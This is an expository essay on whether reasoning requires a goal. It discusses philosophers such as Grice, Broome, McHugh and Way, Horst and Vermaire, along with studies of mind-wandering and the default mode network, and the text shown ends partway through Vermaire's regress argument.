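# Whether Reasoning Must Be Goal-Directed, and What Undirected Thought in Brains and Machines Shows

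## What is meant by reasoning, goals and undirected thought

Reasoning is the thinking by which people get from things they already believe or intend to something further. Many reference works add that it serves a goal, but people often reach conclusions they were not looking for. Philosophers have long argued over whether belief and inference have an aim. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied what people think about when they have no particular task, and which brain regions are active then. More recently, researchers have left language-model agents (programs in which an AI text model selects its own next actions) running with no assigned task. This work bears on whether a goal is part of the definition of reasoning or only tends to accompany it.

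Ruth is sitting at her kitchen table, wondering whether the hardware shop is open. She remembers that today is a public holiday and that the shops in her town close on public holidays, so she concludes that the shop is shut. In a second case, she hasn't wondered about the shop at all. She is in the shower, thinking about her sister's new flat, when it crosses her mind that today is a public holiday, and she realises that the hardware shop must be shut. She reaches the same conclusion from the same two beliefs in both cases, but she was trying to find something out only in the first.

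Nobody doubts that Ruth reasons at the table. Someone who denies that she also reasons in the shower must explain what is missing there, and the obvious candidate is a goal. If she reasons both times, then reasoning often involves a goal, but a goal isn't part of its definition.

### Definitions with and without a goal

Philosophers writing about reasoning usually start from attitudes, which are states such as believing, intending and supposing. On this approach, reasoning is a transition from some attitudes to a further attitude that the thinker bases on them. Inference is the single step in which she draws the conclusion. Paul Boghossian (2018) distinguishes inference from an argument, which is only a set of propositions with one marked as the conclusion. "It rained last night; if it rained last night, the streets are wet; the streets are wet" is an argument whether or not anyone ever thinks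 it. An inference happens when somebody who believes that it rained concludes that the streets are wet. An inference may also end in the loss of an old belief or a change of confidence, and practical reasoning ends in an intention. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, counts unjustified inferences as inferences too.

Whether a thought counts as reasoning depends partly on what "bases on" means. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) give the example of someone looking for lost keys who believes that they are in the bag or the jacket, and that they are not in the jacket, and so concludes that they are in the bag. The first two beliefs cause the third, but causation is not enough for inference. A man's belief that he has to give a speech might make him so nervous that he comes to believe the audience dislikes him, but he would not have inferred the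 second belief from the first. McHugh and Way also require that inference be something the person does, rather than information processing that happens in some part of her without her involvement. A sceptic about the shower case could therefore argue that Ruth's realisation perhaps fails to be reasoning because some process merely delivered it to her, not because she lacked a goal. These two objections are easy to confuse, but evidence that she was passive is not evidence that she had no goal, or the reverse.

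Inference is also much narrower than the activity that usually surrounds it. In *Judgment's aimless heart*, Vermaire (2024) describes asking a friend, Winifred, to buy gin for a party. She pauses to consider, recalls that it is Sunday and that the local stores sell no liquor on Sundays, and concludes that she can't buy gin today. Her considering and recalling are inquiry, which has a goal. The step from what she recalls to her conclusion is the inference, and whether that step has a goal of its own is a separate question. Ruth both inquires and infers at the kitchen table, but in the shower she seems to infer without inquiring.

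Psychologists and engineers more often include a goal in their definitions of reasoning. Hopkins (2019), in *Reasoning (psychology)*, an entry in Lancaster University's glossary of child development, defines it as "goal-directed cognitive activity" that may draw on formal logic or on everyday knowledge. Haton and Haton (2012), in *Reasoning*, an engineering reference on knowledge-based computer systems, define it as a sequence of statements or symbols directed towards a goal, such as convincing, deciding or explaining. However, the *reasoning* entry in the Cognitive Atlas, an online catalogue of concepts in cognitive science, mentions no goal and gives a circular definition, drawing conclusions "through the use of reason".

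None of these entries gives a reason for its wording. In *A taxonomy of thinking*, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird at least uses the goal to classify thought. He sorts thought by a series of questions, starting with whether it has a goal. He classes thought without a goal, including dreams and daydreams, as associative thinking, and the rest as problem solving. Problem solving is calculation if each step determines the next, as when someone multiplies twenty by thirteen. If it leaves choices open, it is creation when it has no explicit starting point and reasoning when it does. Reasoning is induction if the conclusion rules out more possibilities than the premises do, and deduction otherwise. Reasoning without a goal is therefore impossible in this scheme, because he sets aside thought without a goal before he distinguishes reasoning from other kinds of thought.

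Johnson-Laird's own example of goalless thought is somewhat hard to fit into his scheme. The example is Molly Bloom's soliloquy at the end of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. Lying in bed, she recalls that a Mrs Riordan left her family nothing in her will, and the memory triggers the judgment "greatest miser ever". Johnson-Laird argues that a ready-made association cannot account for this, since the judgment may never have occurred to her before. But a new judgment that arises from a remembered fact, and that the fact supports, looks much like an inference. He could reply that it might be a brief piece of reasoning within a daydream, since he allows that people can carry out a calculation in the middle of one. That reasoning would then need a goal of its own, however, and it is hard to find one in the passage. He could also say that the memory only triggered the judgment and that Molly did not base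 the judgment on it. That may be right, but then her thought fails to count as reasoning because the judgment is not based on the memory, whether or not she has a goal.

Another of his examples is a newspaper report that a victim was stabbed in a cinema while the suspect was on an express train to Edinburgh. Most readers conclude that the suspect is innocent, hardly noticing that they have assumed that nobody can be in two places at once and that express trains to Edinburgh have no cinemas. In an earlier chapter, *Logical Thinking*, Johnson-Laird (1985) distinguished rapid, effortless implicit inferences like these from the explicit ones people make when answering questions and solving problems. Ruth's realisation in the shower fits neither category neatly. It is quick and answers no question she had asked, but its conclusion is fully conscious and she could give her grounds if asked.

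### Hobbes and James

Long before experimental psychology, Thomas Hobbes divided trains of thought into those "without design" and those regulated by a desire, in the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) called *Of the Consequence or Train of Imaginations*. A regulated train works back from the thing wanted to the means of getting it, then to the means of getting those means, until it reaches something the thinker can do. The desired end keeps coming to mind and brings the thoughts back when they start to stray. Unregulated thoughts wander as they do in a dream, but Hobbes denied that they are random. He gave the example of somebody who asked what a Roman penny was worth during a conversation about the English civil war. Hobbes traced the question back to the war, which suggested the handing over of the king to his enemies, which suggested the handing over of Christ and then the thirty pence paid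 for it.

The penny example shows that undirected thought can be coherent, but not that it can be reasoning. Nobody in the story draws a conclusion. Each thought leads to the next through resemblance or past association, and none is a reason to believe the one that follows.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described reveries in which a sunset may call up a ship's deck from last summer and the companions of the voyage, or else solar myths, Homer and the Greek alphabet. Such a train of thought can end in a sensible act, as when the dreamer remembers a duty and writes to a friend abroad, or takes down the lexicon and studies Greek. James called this thought rational but would "hardly" call it reasoning in a strict sense. He remarked that what a true act of reasoning yields is apt to be something "voluntarily sought", but he chose the ability to deal with novel data, rather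 than the presence of a goal, as the technical difference. Someone who thinks only by association is stuck when a thing reminds them of nothing, while a reasoner picks out one feature of the thing, M, and infers whatever goes with M.

By that test Ruth may well reason in the shower. She takes this particular Monday, picks out the fact that it is a public holiday, and draws the consequence. If she had merely formed a habit of thinking "shut" on certain Mondays, James would have called it association. Goals still matter in his account, because he held that no property of a thing is essential in itself and that which one a thinker picks out depends on her interests. For example, paper is a writing surface to someone with a letter to write and fuel to someone with a fire to light. So for James a reasoner always has purposes that shape what she notices, but it does not follow that she must be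 pursuing one of them when she reaches a conclusion.

### Three things "goal" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal", which can refer to an end the thinker holds, to what a process is for, or to a standard by which the result is judged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* describes a parallel debate in which philosophers interpret "belief aims at truth" in all three ways.

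An explicit end is a goal that the thinker represents and tries to achieve by thinking. Ruth's explicit end at the kitchen table is to find out whether the shop is open. She does not have to keep repeating it to herself, but it explains why she tries to remember the date, and she stops when she has her answer.

A functional aim is what a process is for, owing to its dispositions, evolution, training or design, whether or not anyone has it in mind. Vermaire's examples are a gallbladder, which releases bile to aid digestion, and houseplants, which turn towards the sun. Psychologists have proposed functional aims for reasoning as a whole. Mercier and Sperber's theory, which *The Reasoning Process* summarises, is that the function of reasoning is to convince other people and to evaluate the arguments they use to convince us. If that is correct, Ruth's capacity to reason has a social function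 even when she uses it alone.

A standard of correctness is a measure that applies to a piece of thinking regardless of what the thinker wanted from it. *Norms of Reasoning* (2024) points out that we can assess a step in reasoning separately from its starting points. A person with wicked intentions and stupid beliefs about how to carry them out may still reason correctly from them to a means, while someone else with the same intentions and beliefs reasons incorrectly. A thinker can also achieve an end without meeting the standard. Suppose Ruth goes over the evidence about a lump in her neck because she wants to feel reassured. She may achieve that end through reasoning that is bad by the ordinary standard, since her premises do not support her conclusion.

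Philosophers often claim that an aim is constitutive of a kind of process, meaning that a process without that aim would not be of that kind. The encyclopedia gives the example of concealing. Putting a key under a mat is concealing it only if the person intends that someone not find it. Its example of a constitutive norm is chess, where a move must be open to assessment by the rules to count as a chess move. Concealing requires an agent with a purpose, whereas the rules of chess apply even to a player who does not care whether she wins. McHugh and Way, in *What is Reasoning?*, hold that reasoning is a functional kind whose constitutive aim is to get fitting attitudes, roughly those that suit their objects, and that this aim determines what counts as good reasoning. Someone could accept this standard for good reasoning and still question whether it depends on an aim.

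Once these senses are distinguished, the original question has three possible answers. The explicit-end thesis is that a transition counts as reasoning only if the thinker makes it for the sake of a goal she represents. The functional-aim thesis is that the process must serve some purpose, but the thinker need not represent it. The no-aim thesis is that reasoning requires neither, and that basing a new attitude on old ones is enough. Defenders of the no-aim thesis can still accept that reasoning is subject to standards.

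One clear case of inference in someone with no relevant end would refute the explicit-end thesis, so observations of idle minds are important evidence about it. They help less in choosing between the other two theses, because a process keeps its function while a person daydreams. Clear cases are also harder to find than the shower example suggests. Ruth may have been meaning to buy paint all week. If so, her realisation served a standing goal even though she was not pursuing it, and a determined defender of explicit ends will say that this goal was directing her thinking all along.

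Thought is undirected when neither an explicit goal nor guidance is steering it. Guidance is the regulation of attention that makes a distracted person feel pulled back to her topic. Mind-wandering is the form of undirected thought that psychologists have studied most, though they disagree about how to define it.

### Two brain networks and what a scanner measures

Most of what neuroscientists know about the brain in idle moments comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby vessels bring in more oxygen-rich blood than the cells use. The scanner can detect this change because blood with oxygen behaves differently in a magnetic field from blood without it. The signal peaks around five seconds after the neural activity, by which time Hobbes's companion would already have got from the war to the penny. Each point in the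 image also covers hundreds of thousands of neurons. The familiar coloured maps make changes in activity look larger than they are. As a researcher explains in BrainFacts' *What Your Brain Does When You're Doing Nothing*, the maps show the difference between two conditions with the background subtracted, and that difference is within about 10 percent. A region that "lights up" is working slightly harder than it did in the comparison, and the whole brain is active in both conditions.

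The default mode network (DMN) is a set of connected brain regions that are usually more active when a person is resting than when she is attending to a task in the outside world. BrainFacts' *A Brief Introduction to the Default Mode Network* lists the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead; the medial parietal cortex, further back on the inner faces of the two hemispheres; and the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus and are important for memory. The posterior cingulate cortex, next to the medial parietal region, is another main hub. These areas lie far apart, and Quanta Magazine's *What Your Brain Is Doing When You're Not Doing Anything* (2024) describes them as seemingly unrelated, but researchers call them a network because their activity tends to rise and fall together. Researchers have defined the network only over the past two decades or so, and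 they still disagree about what it does.

The executive network, also called the central executive or frontoparietal control network, connects regions on the outer side of the frontal and parietal lobes, especially the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in the frontal lobes. Its activity rises during demanding tasks such as holding a string of digits in mind, switching between rules or suppressing a habitual response. Multiplying twenty by thirteen would engage it. Matching the executive network with reasoning and the DMN with reverie would not by itself settle how reasoning should be defined.

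In brain-scanning studies, "task" and "rest" describe the experimenter's instructions rather than the volunteer's goals. A task is an instruction such as pressing a button when a letter repeats, and rest usually means lying still with the eyes closed or fixed on a cross. A volunteer told to rest may spend the time planning how to get her hall painted before her sister visits, which has an explicit goal and takes a good deal of reasoning, but the experimenter will still record it as rest. She may also press the button by habit during a task while her mind is on nothing in particular. Activity that rises when a task stops is therefore evidence about the absence of an instruction. Researchers need other evidence, usually the volunteer's own report, to tell whether she also had no goal.

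## Arguments that reasoning must have an aim

Several philosophers have argued that reasoning must have an aim. If the aim has to be an explicit goal, Ruth did not reason in the shower, because she wasn't trying to find out anything about the shop. But most of these philosophers require something weaker, and on their accounts she probably did reason.

### Thoughts that are too good to be reasoning

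Paul Grice lectured on reasoning in Oxford at the end of the 1970s, and the lectures were published after his death as *Aspects of Reason* (2001). He started from a simple model in which a person reasons by entertaining some initial propositions and then others, each of which follows from earlier ones by an acceptable principle of inference. In the chapter *Reason and Reasoning*, he discussed three kinds of thinking that fit this model badly: misreasoning, incomplete reasoning, and thinking that is "too good to be reasoning".

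Grice could accommodate misreasoning by requiring only that the thinker take her steps to be valid, but incomplete reasoning is harder to accommodate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of Jill, who thinks that Jack has broken his crown but is an Englishman, and so will be brave. She has no unspoken premise in mind. If somebody asks her why his bravery follows, she may say that all the English are brave, or only that they are brave when they break their crowns, but she makes up the premise as she answers.

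The thinking that is too good to be clearly reasoning is valid but trivial. Gilbert Harman's 2003 review of Grice's book, reproduced in The Grice Club's *Why Grice Found Kant Boring* (2011), mentions inferring P from P, and inferring P from P and Q. For example, someone could infer that it is raining from the fact that it is raining and it is Tuesday, then keep inferring that it is raining from the fact that it is raining. Grice thought that we would call such performances reasoning reluctantly, if at all, and that some of them fall short because they are "aimless or pointless". *Grice on rationality* (Giarolo, 2018) quotes him as saying that his model had left out "the conception of reasoning as an activity, as something with goals and purposes".

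As premises and conclusion, the argument is:

1. Someone who infers P from P, or P from P and Q, moves from one thought to another by a valid principle.
2. What she does is not reasoning.
3. It is not reasoning because it has no purpose.
4. So thinking must have a purpose to be reasoning.

Grice's own theory of conversation casts some doubt on the claim that she isn't reasoning. He held that speakers convey more than they strictly say. Someone who says that a red pillar box seems red suggests that its colour is in doubt, but the statement is true, because the box does seem red. The blogger at The Grice Club applies this to the trivial inferences, arguing that it may be odd to call them reasoning but still true.

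Even if Grice's examples aren't reasoning, their lack of purpose may not be the explanation. Nobody acquires a new belief by inferring P from P, and someone who believes P and Q presumably believes P already. If reasoning has to produce a further attitude, that is enough to rule these cases out. Ruth's realisation in the shower helps to separate the two explanations, because it gives her a new belief without serving any purpose she has at the time. Calling it reasoning seems much less strained than calling the step from P to P reasoning, which suggests that Grice's examples fail mostly because they are trivial. But a logic student may write "P" beneath "P and Q" as one line of a long proof. Her step is trivial but has a purpose, and most people would call it part of her reasoning. That gives Grice some support, although the step may count only because the proof as a whole leads to something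 new.

Grice's wording is also weaker than the conclusion above. He wrote that reasoning is "characteristically addressed to problems", which allows for exceptions, just as saying that birds characteristically fly allows for penguins. Giarolo goes further, writing that reasoning, as an activity, must be directed to goals, but then adds only that reasoning entirely without purpose would be unusual. To conclude that reasoning must have an aim, Grice would need some reason to think that purposeless reasoning is impossible and not just rare.

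One possible reason is his view that the idea of good reasoning comes before the idea of reasoning. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "reasoning" applies to good reasoning and to whatever comes close enough to it. If good reasoning solves problems, idle reasoning might be a marginal case at best. But it would still be reasoning, and it is hard to see why Ruth's inference in the shower would be worse than the same inference at the kitchen table.

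Grice's definition of informal reasoning requires an intention. In Harman's report of it, a person reasons from A to B if she thinks that A and intends that, in thinking B, she should be thinking the conclusion of a formally valid argument from A with suitable premises added. She must intend that B should follow, but she need not intend that it should solve a problem. Jill's thought about Jack just occurs to her and convinces her, and she still counts as intending it to follow. Ruth could have the same intention in the shower. The definition also allows the step from P to P, because P follows from P. The encyclopedia's version therefore requires the argument to be non-trivial, and with that addition Grice no longer needs to appeal to purposes to exclude the cases that led him to introduce them.

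Purposes seem to matter to the longer activity of working something out. Grice describes a speaker who has promised a series of talks, hasn't begun to think about them, and now has to supply the titles. The speaker runs through possibilities, wonders whether to cancel, and remembers how things have gone in the past. Little of this is a sequence of valid steps, but the speaker is reasoning, and the problem of finding titles connects the thoughts. Grice also noticed that somebody who applied the rules of logic whenever she could would never stop inferring. Purposes, along with limited attention and memory, help to explain why people stop and why they draw only a few of the countless conclusions open to them. This concerns which inferences people make and when, and it doesn't follow that each inference needs a purpose to count as an inference.

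### Reasoning as something we do

Another argument starts from the fact that reasoning is active. Boghossian, in a 2014 paper that Horst quotes in *How Reasoning Aims at Truth*, writes that reasoning is something we do with the aim of figuring out what our other beliefs support. One might argue that reasoning must have an aim because everything we do has one. But people hum and drum their fingers without aiming at anything, so a defender of this argument needs to give a reason to think reasoning is different.

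John Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) describes reasoning as an activity without including an aim in its definition. Broome calls it "a rule-governed operation on the contents of your conscious attitudes" (quoted in McHugh and Way, *Broome on Reasoning*). In his standard example, someone believes that it is raining and that if it is raining the snow will melt, and concludes that the snow will melt. She follows the rule that takes her from believing p, and believing that if p then q, to believing q. Broome explains rule-following by dispositions: the thinker is disposed to do as the rule requires, and the result is disposed to seem right to her, where seeming right includes her being able to check the result by repeating the process. He doesn't explain it by an intention to follow the rule, because she would then have to work out what the rule requires, which would be more reasoning.

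Broome also describes reasoning as a means of satisfying the requirements of rationality, such as the requirement to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. But this is part of his account of what makes reasoning correct. A thinker can reason without trying to satisfy any such requirement.

McHugh and Way object that Broome's definition counts too much as reasoning. A person could follow a rule of believing whatever occurs to her, or of intending to murder everyone whenever she believes anything. An arachnophobe could follow a rule of dropping any attitude to the proposition that there is a spider around, so as to avoid panicking. None of these people need be reasoning. Broome considers a rule that leads from the two beliefs about rain and snow to the belief that you hear trumpets, and he insists that someone who derives that belief by following the rule is reasoning. McHugh and Way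 reply that she could follow it while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. If "derives" means "infers", Broome is right but his definition is circular. McHugh and Way seem to be right if it means only that the old beliefs cause the new one in a regular way.

Their examples show that Broome's definition lacks something, but not that the missing element is an aim. A defender of the no-aim thesis could say that the woman who hears trumpets doesn't base her new belief on the old ones, because she doesn't treat the weather as a reason to believe it. The defender could develop this reply using Ralph Wedgwood's account, on which a person reasons when she forms an attitude in direct response to states of mind that make it rational. McHugh and Way object that people also reason badly. Someone may believe that if Jane had a beer there are none left, find that there are none left,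 and conclude that Jane had a beer. Someone else might have drunk the last one, so these beliefs don't make the conclusion rational, but the person who drew it was still reasoning.

Wedgwood could say that bad reasoners respond to what they wrongly treat as a reason. McHugh and Way suspect that treating something as a reason is just reasoning from it, which would make the account circular. They add that basing a belief on a reason needs explaining as much as reasoning does. A brain haemorrhage might leave someone compulsively forming a belief whenever she took there to be a reason for it, but this connection between the apparent reason and the belief would be the wrong sort for basing. Defenders of the no-aim thesis therefore need an account of basing, and McHugh and Way think such an account would have to mention an aim.

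### Does the standard of good reasoning come from an aim?

Their main argument for an aim begins with the fact that reasoning can be good or bad.

1. Reasoning can be good or bad as reasoning, and not merely useful or useless for some further end.
2. A standard of this kind comes from the point of the activity.
3. The point of reasoning does not come from a convention, as the point of chess does.
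4. So reasoning is like building a house: an activity counts as reasoning only if the aim regulates it.

Building a house requires trying to provide shelter, even if the house turns out to provide it poorly. Chess requires no such aim, because its conventions determine what counts as winning.

McHugh and Way (2016) argue in *What is Good Reasoning?* that reasoning aims at fitting attitudes. An attitude is fitting when its object meets the standard for that attitude. It is fitting to fear an onrushing tiger but not an onrushing kitten. A belief is fitting when it is true, and an intention is fitting when the act is worth choosing, such as phoning your mother on her birthday. On their view, good reasoning leads from fitting attitudes to further fitting attitudes, other things being equal. Someone can still reason well from bad starting points, as in Bernard Williams's example of a person who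 wants gin, mistakes a glass of petrol for it, and reasons to an intention to take a sip.

They prefer this standard to Broome's partly because a person can become more coherent by reasoning badly. Suppose someone believes that she ought to apologise but doesn't intend to. She might think "I'm not going to apologise, so it's okay not to" and give up that belief, which would remove the conflict with her intentions. Getting things right also seems worth aiming at, whereas coherence for its own sake may not be.

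It is less clear that the standard has to come from an aim. McHugh and Way consider Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that there are standards for being a good tiger or a good beefsteak tomato, though neither is for anything. They reply that any such standards come from what it is for an organism to flourish, and reasoning isn't an organism. A more obvious alternative is that perhaps an inference is good when the thinker's premises support her conclusion. The standard would then come from a relation between the things she believes, whatever her aim.

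McHugh and Way could ask why that relation should matter to a change of belief if the change isn't meant to get things right. One answer is that a false belief is incorrect however the believer came to have it, so a way of forming beliefs that leads from truths to falsehoods is defective for that reason alone. McHugh and Way instead use the aim of reasoning to help explain what makes a belief correct. They think that reasoning towards beliefs aims at truth, and that beliefs themselves don't literally aim at anything. Their argument is therefore much more persuasive to someone who already accepts this kind of explanation.

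The contrast with chess also gives too little support to the comparison with house-building. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped it, but no aim regulates a heart in the way a builder's aim regulates building. McHugh and Way answer the suggestion that evolution supplies the point of reasoning by arguing that thinkers with a different evolutionary history could still reason. And if human reasoning evolved to win arguments, as Mercier and Sperber's theory implies, it is hard to see why biased reasoning that wins them should count as bad.

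They give three more reasons to think that an aim regulates reasoning. First, people cannot reason in any way they like. Second, when someone reasons about a definite question, the aim of answering it correctly plainly guides her. Third, even when she has formulated no question, her reasoning has a direction that distinguishes it from "merely drifting in thought" and explains where it goes and where it stops. The second point applies only to cases like Ruth's at the kitchen table. The third applies to her thinking in the shower, but a drifting train of thought can contain a step that doesn't drift. Ruth's mind wanders from her sister's flat to the public holiday, but she moves from the holiday to the closed shop because the holiday is a reason to think the shop is closed.

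A published reply, *Fittingness and Good Reasoning*, objects that some transitions preserve fittingness without being good reasoning. McHugh and Way had already discussed a similar problem. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Someone who believed the axioms and jumped straight to the conjecture would move from truths to a truth, but she would not reason correctly. McHugh and Way therefore add that the thinker must be in a position to be sensitive to the fact that the step preserves correctness. Getting fitting attitudes then no longer fixes the standard by itself, because how the thinker gets them also matters. This weakens the argument from the standard to the aim, but it doesn't show that reasoning has no aim. McHugh and Way say that philosophers with a different view of the aim can accept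 the rest of their approach.

### An aim the thinker need not have in mind

People often pursue an aim by intending to achieve it, believing that some act will do so, and reasoning from that intention and belief to an intention to act. If people pursued the aim of reasoning this way, every piece of reasoning would require an earlier one. McHugh and Way avoid this regress by saying that a thinker can be sensitive to whether a step preserves fittingness without representing it as doing so.

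This sensitivity consists in dispositions at two levels. Someone is disposed to follow ordinary rules, such as believing what people tell her. She also has higher-order dispositions to change or override those rules when following them would lead her astray. If she believes Joe is a liar, she doesn't accept what he tells her. If she believes p and that if p then q, but q strikes her as very improbable, she may give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting q. If she often infers p from q and "if p then q", she will stop once she sees that this is a fallacy, at least while she bears it in mind. McHugh and Way describe this pattern as following a general rule: in revising your attitudes, get fitting ones and not unfitting ones. The rule doesn't require anyone to start revising her attitudes.

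On this account Ruth can reason in the shower without trying to find anything out, even though the idea just came to her. Whether she is reasoning depends on whether she would have held back from drawing the conclusion if, say, she had remembered a sign in the shop's window saying it would open on the holiday. McHugh and Way allow that an unconscious process, though not itself reasoning, may make a possible consequence occur to her, and that endorsing it can then be a step in reasoning.

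The aim can also differ from anything the thinker is trying to do. A mathematician who assumes the opposite of what she wants to prove may be trying to derive a contradiction, which is not a truth. McHugh and Way reply that she makes the assumption without believing it, that her later steps have to fit the assumed situation, and that her reasoning ends in a belief that is supposed to be true. The constitutive aim of her reasoning is therefore a true belief, even though she is explicitly trying to reach a contradiction. They also accept that a conscious transition from seeing something red to believing that it is red can be reasoning, because a thinker who knew that the light was red would not make it. Few people would say that someone who notices a red cup is pursuing a goal, so this kind of aim is very undemanding.

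Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, argues that McHugh and Way's account is too undemanding to explain, as they want it to, why some thoughts are absurd. An example is "The streets are wet, so it rained, but wet streets don't support the conclusion that it rained". Hlobil calls a thought absurd when the thinker can't have it consciously without being aware of a clash in her own mind. Other irrational thinking isn't absurd in this way. For example, a gambler can expect tails because the last toss was heads and notice nothing wrong.

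Some philosophers explain the absurdity by what Boghossian calls the Taking Condition, which is that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The person who says that wet streets don't support the conclusion would then be contradicting what she herself takes to be true. McHugh and Way reject any strong version of the condition. They explain the absurdity instead by saying that she is aiming at a true belief by a means she admits is unreliable.

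Hlobil's counterexample is vision. People are disposed to see things as they are, and their vision adjusts when it goes wrong. Someone who wears inverting glasses sees the world upside down at first, but the right way up after several days. By the two-level account, vision therefore aims at accuracy. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, a person can know that the lines are equal and still see them as unequal without absurdity. So having an aim of this kind doesn't make it absurd to proceed in a way you believe to be unreliable.

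McHugh and Way could answer that reasoning, unlike seeing, is active, conscious and something the whole person does. Hlobil finds that none of these additions helps. McHugh and Way explain why reasoning is active by its aim, so calling it active adds nothing beyond the aim. Being conscious of how the illusion works doesn't make it absurd to see the lines as unequal. And even if reasoning responds to the thinker's beliefs about what is reliable, that may not be enough, because intuitions also respond to such beliefs, if slowly. Many people who have learned that their intuitions about infinite sets are unreliable still find it intuitive that there are more natural numbers than even ones, and it isn't absurd that they do.

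This is a good objection to McHugh and Way's explanation, although Hlobil allows that they might supplement the explanation or deny that the absurdity needs explaining. The objection does not support the explicit-end thesis. If the Taking Condition is the right explanation, Ruth has to take the fact that it is a holiday to support the conclusion that the shop is shut, and she can do that without having any goal.

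### A power that explains its own exercise

Horst agrees with McHugh and Way that theoretical reasoning, the kind that ends in belief, aims at truth, but he thinks nobody has explained how it does so. An intention to believe the truth would not explain it, because the thinker could carry out that intention only by working out whether the conclusion is true given her evidence, which is already reasoning aimed at truth. Dispositions don't explain it either, since sugar is disposed to dissolve in water but doesn't aim to dissolve. Adding Broome's point that reasoners check and correct themselves may help, but Horst doubts that anyone can say what checking is without assuming that the checker is aiming at truth. Rule-following also fails to explain the aim if it is only a disposition to conform to a rule.

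His own argument begins with what aiming is:

1. An act aims at something if that thing both sets the standard for the act and explains why the act takes place.
2. Reasoning is the exercise of a power whose standard of success is truth.
3. That power fully explains its own exercises.
4. So reasoning aims at truth.

Someone who travels to Nepal aims to climb Everest only if climbing it is both the standard for the trip's success and the reason she went. Her intention sets that standard and explains the trip. A power can set a standard without an intention. Some flowers, for example, have the power to follow the sun, and on a windy day they do it badly. But an ordinary disposition doesn't fully explain its own exercise, because something else has to trigger it. Sugar is soluble and a vase is fragile, but something else has to put the sugar in water or knock the vase off the table.

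Horst thinks reasoning is different because what sets it off is already an exercise of the same power. When Ruth infers from her belief about the holiday that the shop is shut, her believing and her inferring come, on his view, from a single capacity. His evidence is that the two can't be completely separated. Someone who could never infer that tomatoes are coloured would not really believe that tomatoes are red. Swimming and cycling, by contrast, are separate capacities, since a champion swimmer may never have seen a bicycle. If believing and inferring belong to one power, that power needs nothing outside itself to set it going, and Horst calls it self-actualizing.

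This probably isn't a full explanation. Even if Ruth's beliefs are exercises of the same power as her inference, they don't explain why she drew the conclusion in the shower rather than at breakfast. A stray association may explain the timing. That association looks much more like whatever knocked the vase off the table than like a background condition that merely allows the power to operate, though Horst could call it one. He says that uranium decays without any trigger, and that its disposition doesn't fully explain the decay because the timing is random. By the same standard, the power to reason doesn't fully explain an inference whose timing depends on a chance reminder. Perception raises a similar difficulty, since people often form beliefs because of what they happen to see. Horst replies that on several well-established views, perception either involves the same conceptual power or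 can't itself be a reason for belief.

If the argument succeeds, it applies to idle inferences too, because the aim belongs to the power to reason and so to every exercise of that power, whether or not the thinker was looking for an answer. Horst says that the aim distinguishes reasoning from "the mere association of thoughts". That may be right, but the aim doesn't distinguish Ruth's thinking at the table from her thinking in the shower.

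### Which kind of aim the arguments support

Like McHugh and Way, Horst defends a constitutive aim that the thinker need not represent, which is a version of the functional-aim thesis. Broome's definition contains no aim and is closest to the no-aim thesis, unless following a rule is already a way of aiming at something. McHugh and Way think it is, and Horst doesn't dispute this. Grice is harder to place because he builds an intention into reasoning, but the intention is that the conclusion should follow, and he connects reasoning with solving problems only as what usually happens. Boghossian's aim of figuring out what one's beliefs support would be an explicit end if the thinker had to represent it as her goal, and his account would then need an answer to the regress that Horst describes.

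So these arguments give little support to definitions like Hopkins's, at least if a goal is something the thinker has in mind. They support the weaker claim that reasoning must be sensitive to whether it is getting things right, though Vermaire denies that inference needs even that kind of aim.

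## Arguments that drawing a conclusion needs no aim

Vermaire agrees that people often think in order to find out the truth, but he denies that they draw conclusions in order to believe the truth, even in the middle of an inquiry. His main example is Winifred, who was trying to find out whether she could buy gin when she concluded that she couldn't. If even her inference lacked an aim, inferences don't need one, and Ruth could have reasoned in the shower without trying to find anything out.

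### Doing one thing for the sake of another

His argument begins with ordinary action. Suppose a woman at an auction raises her hand to place a bid. Raising it also burns a few calories. She may know this, and may even want to burn more, but she raised her hand only because she thought it was a way of bidding. If the auction accepts only written bids, she has made a mistake, but she was still trying to bid.

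Vermaire generalises from cases like this and argues:

1. If someone rationally does one thing with the aim of achieving another, she does it because of a belief, or a similar state, that represents it as a means to that end.
2. When someone infers a conclusion, she doesn't do so because of a state that represents believing the conclusion as a means to believing the truth.
3. So when someone infers a conclusion, she doesn't rationally aim, in inferring it, at believing the truth.

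The belief about means can be unconscious or weak. A quarterback who throws a desperate last pass may think it very unlikely to win the game, but he throws it because he thinks it might. Someone who buckles a seat belt out of habit is a borderline case. It is hard to tell whether the thought of avoiding injury moves her and, as Vermaire's principle predicts, just as hard to tell whether she is aiming to avoid injury.

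Winifred's premises were about the day of the week and the sale of liquor, not about her own beliefs or how to acquire true ones. Vermaire argues that she also couldn't have started from a premise about which belief would be true. Thinking that it would be true to believe she can't buy gin amounts to thinking that she can't buy gin, and she had no opinion about that until she drew the conclusion. She can see afterwards that she has gained a true belief, but that thought comes too late to explain why she made the inference.

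### How the regress starts again

A defender of the truth-aim could reply that Winifred had the missing belief in the background. Her reasoning would then look like this:

1. It is Sunday.
2. No store in town sells liquor on a Sunday.
3. If I believed that I can't buy gin today, I would be believing something true.
4. So I can't buy gin today.

With line 3 in place, Winifred could draw the conclusion in order to believe the truth. But she had no view about the gin when her friend asked, so she must have formed the belief in line 3 while she was thinking. If she formed it without aiming at the truth, she took an important step in her reasoning without that aim. If she did aim at the truth, she must already have formed another belief, that line 3 would be a true thing to believe, and the same two possibilities apply to that belief. She can't have formed infinitely many beliefs in under a minute,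 so she must have formed at least one without aiming at the truth.

Trusting a general rule doesn't help. Winifred may always have believed that inferring q from p and "if p then q" gives her true beliefs. But this belief isn't about gin. She still has to infer from it that, in this case, the true thing to believe is that she can't buy gin, and that inference raises the same problem.

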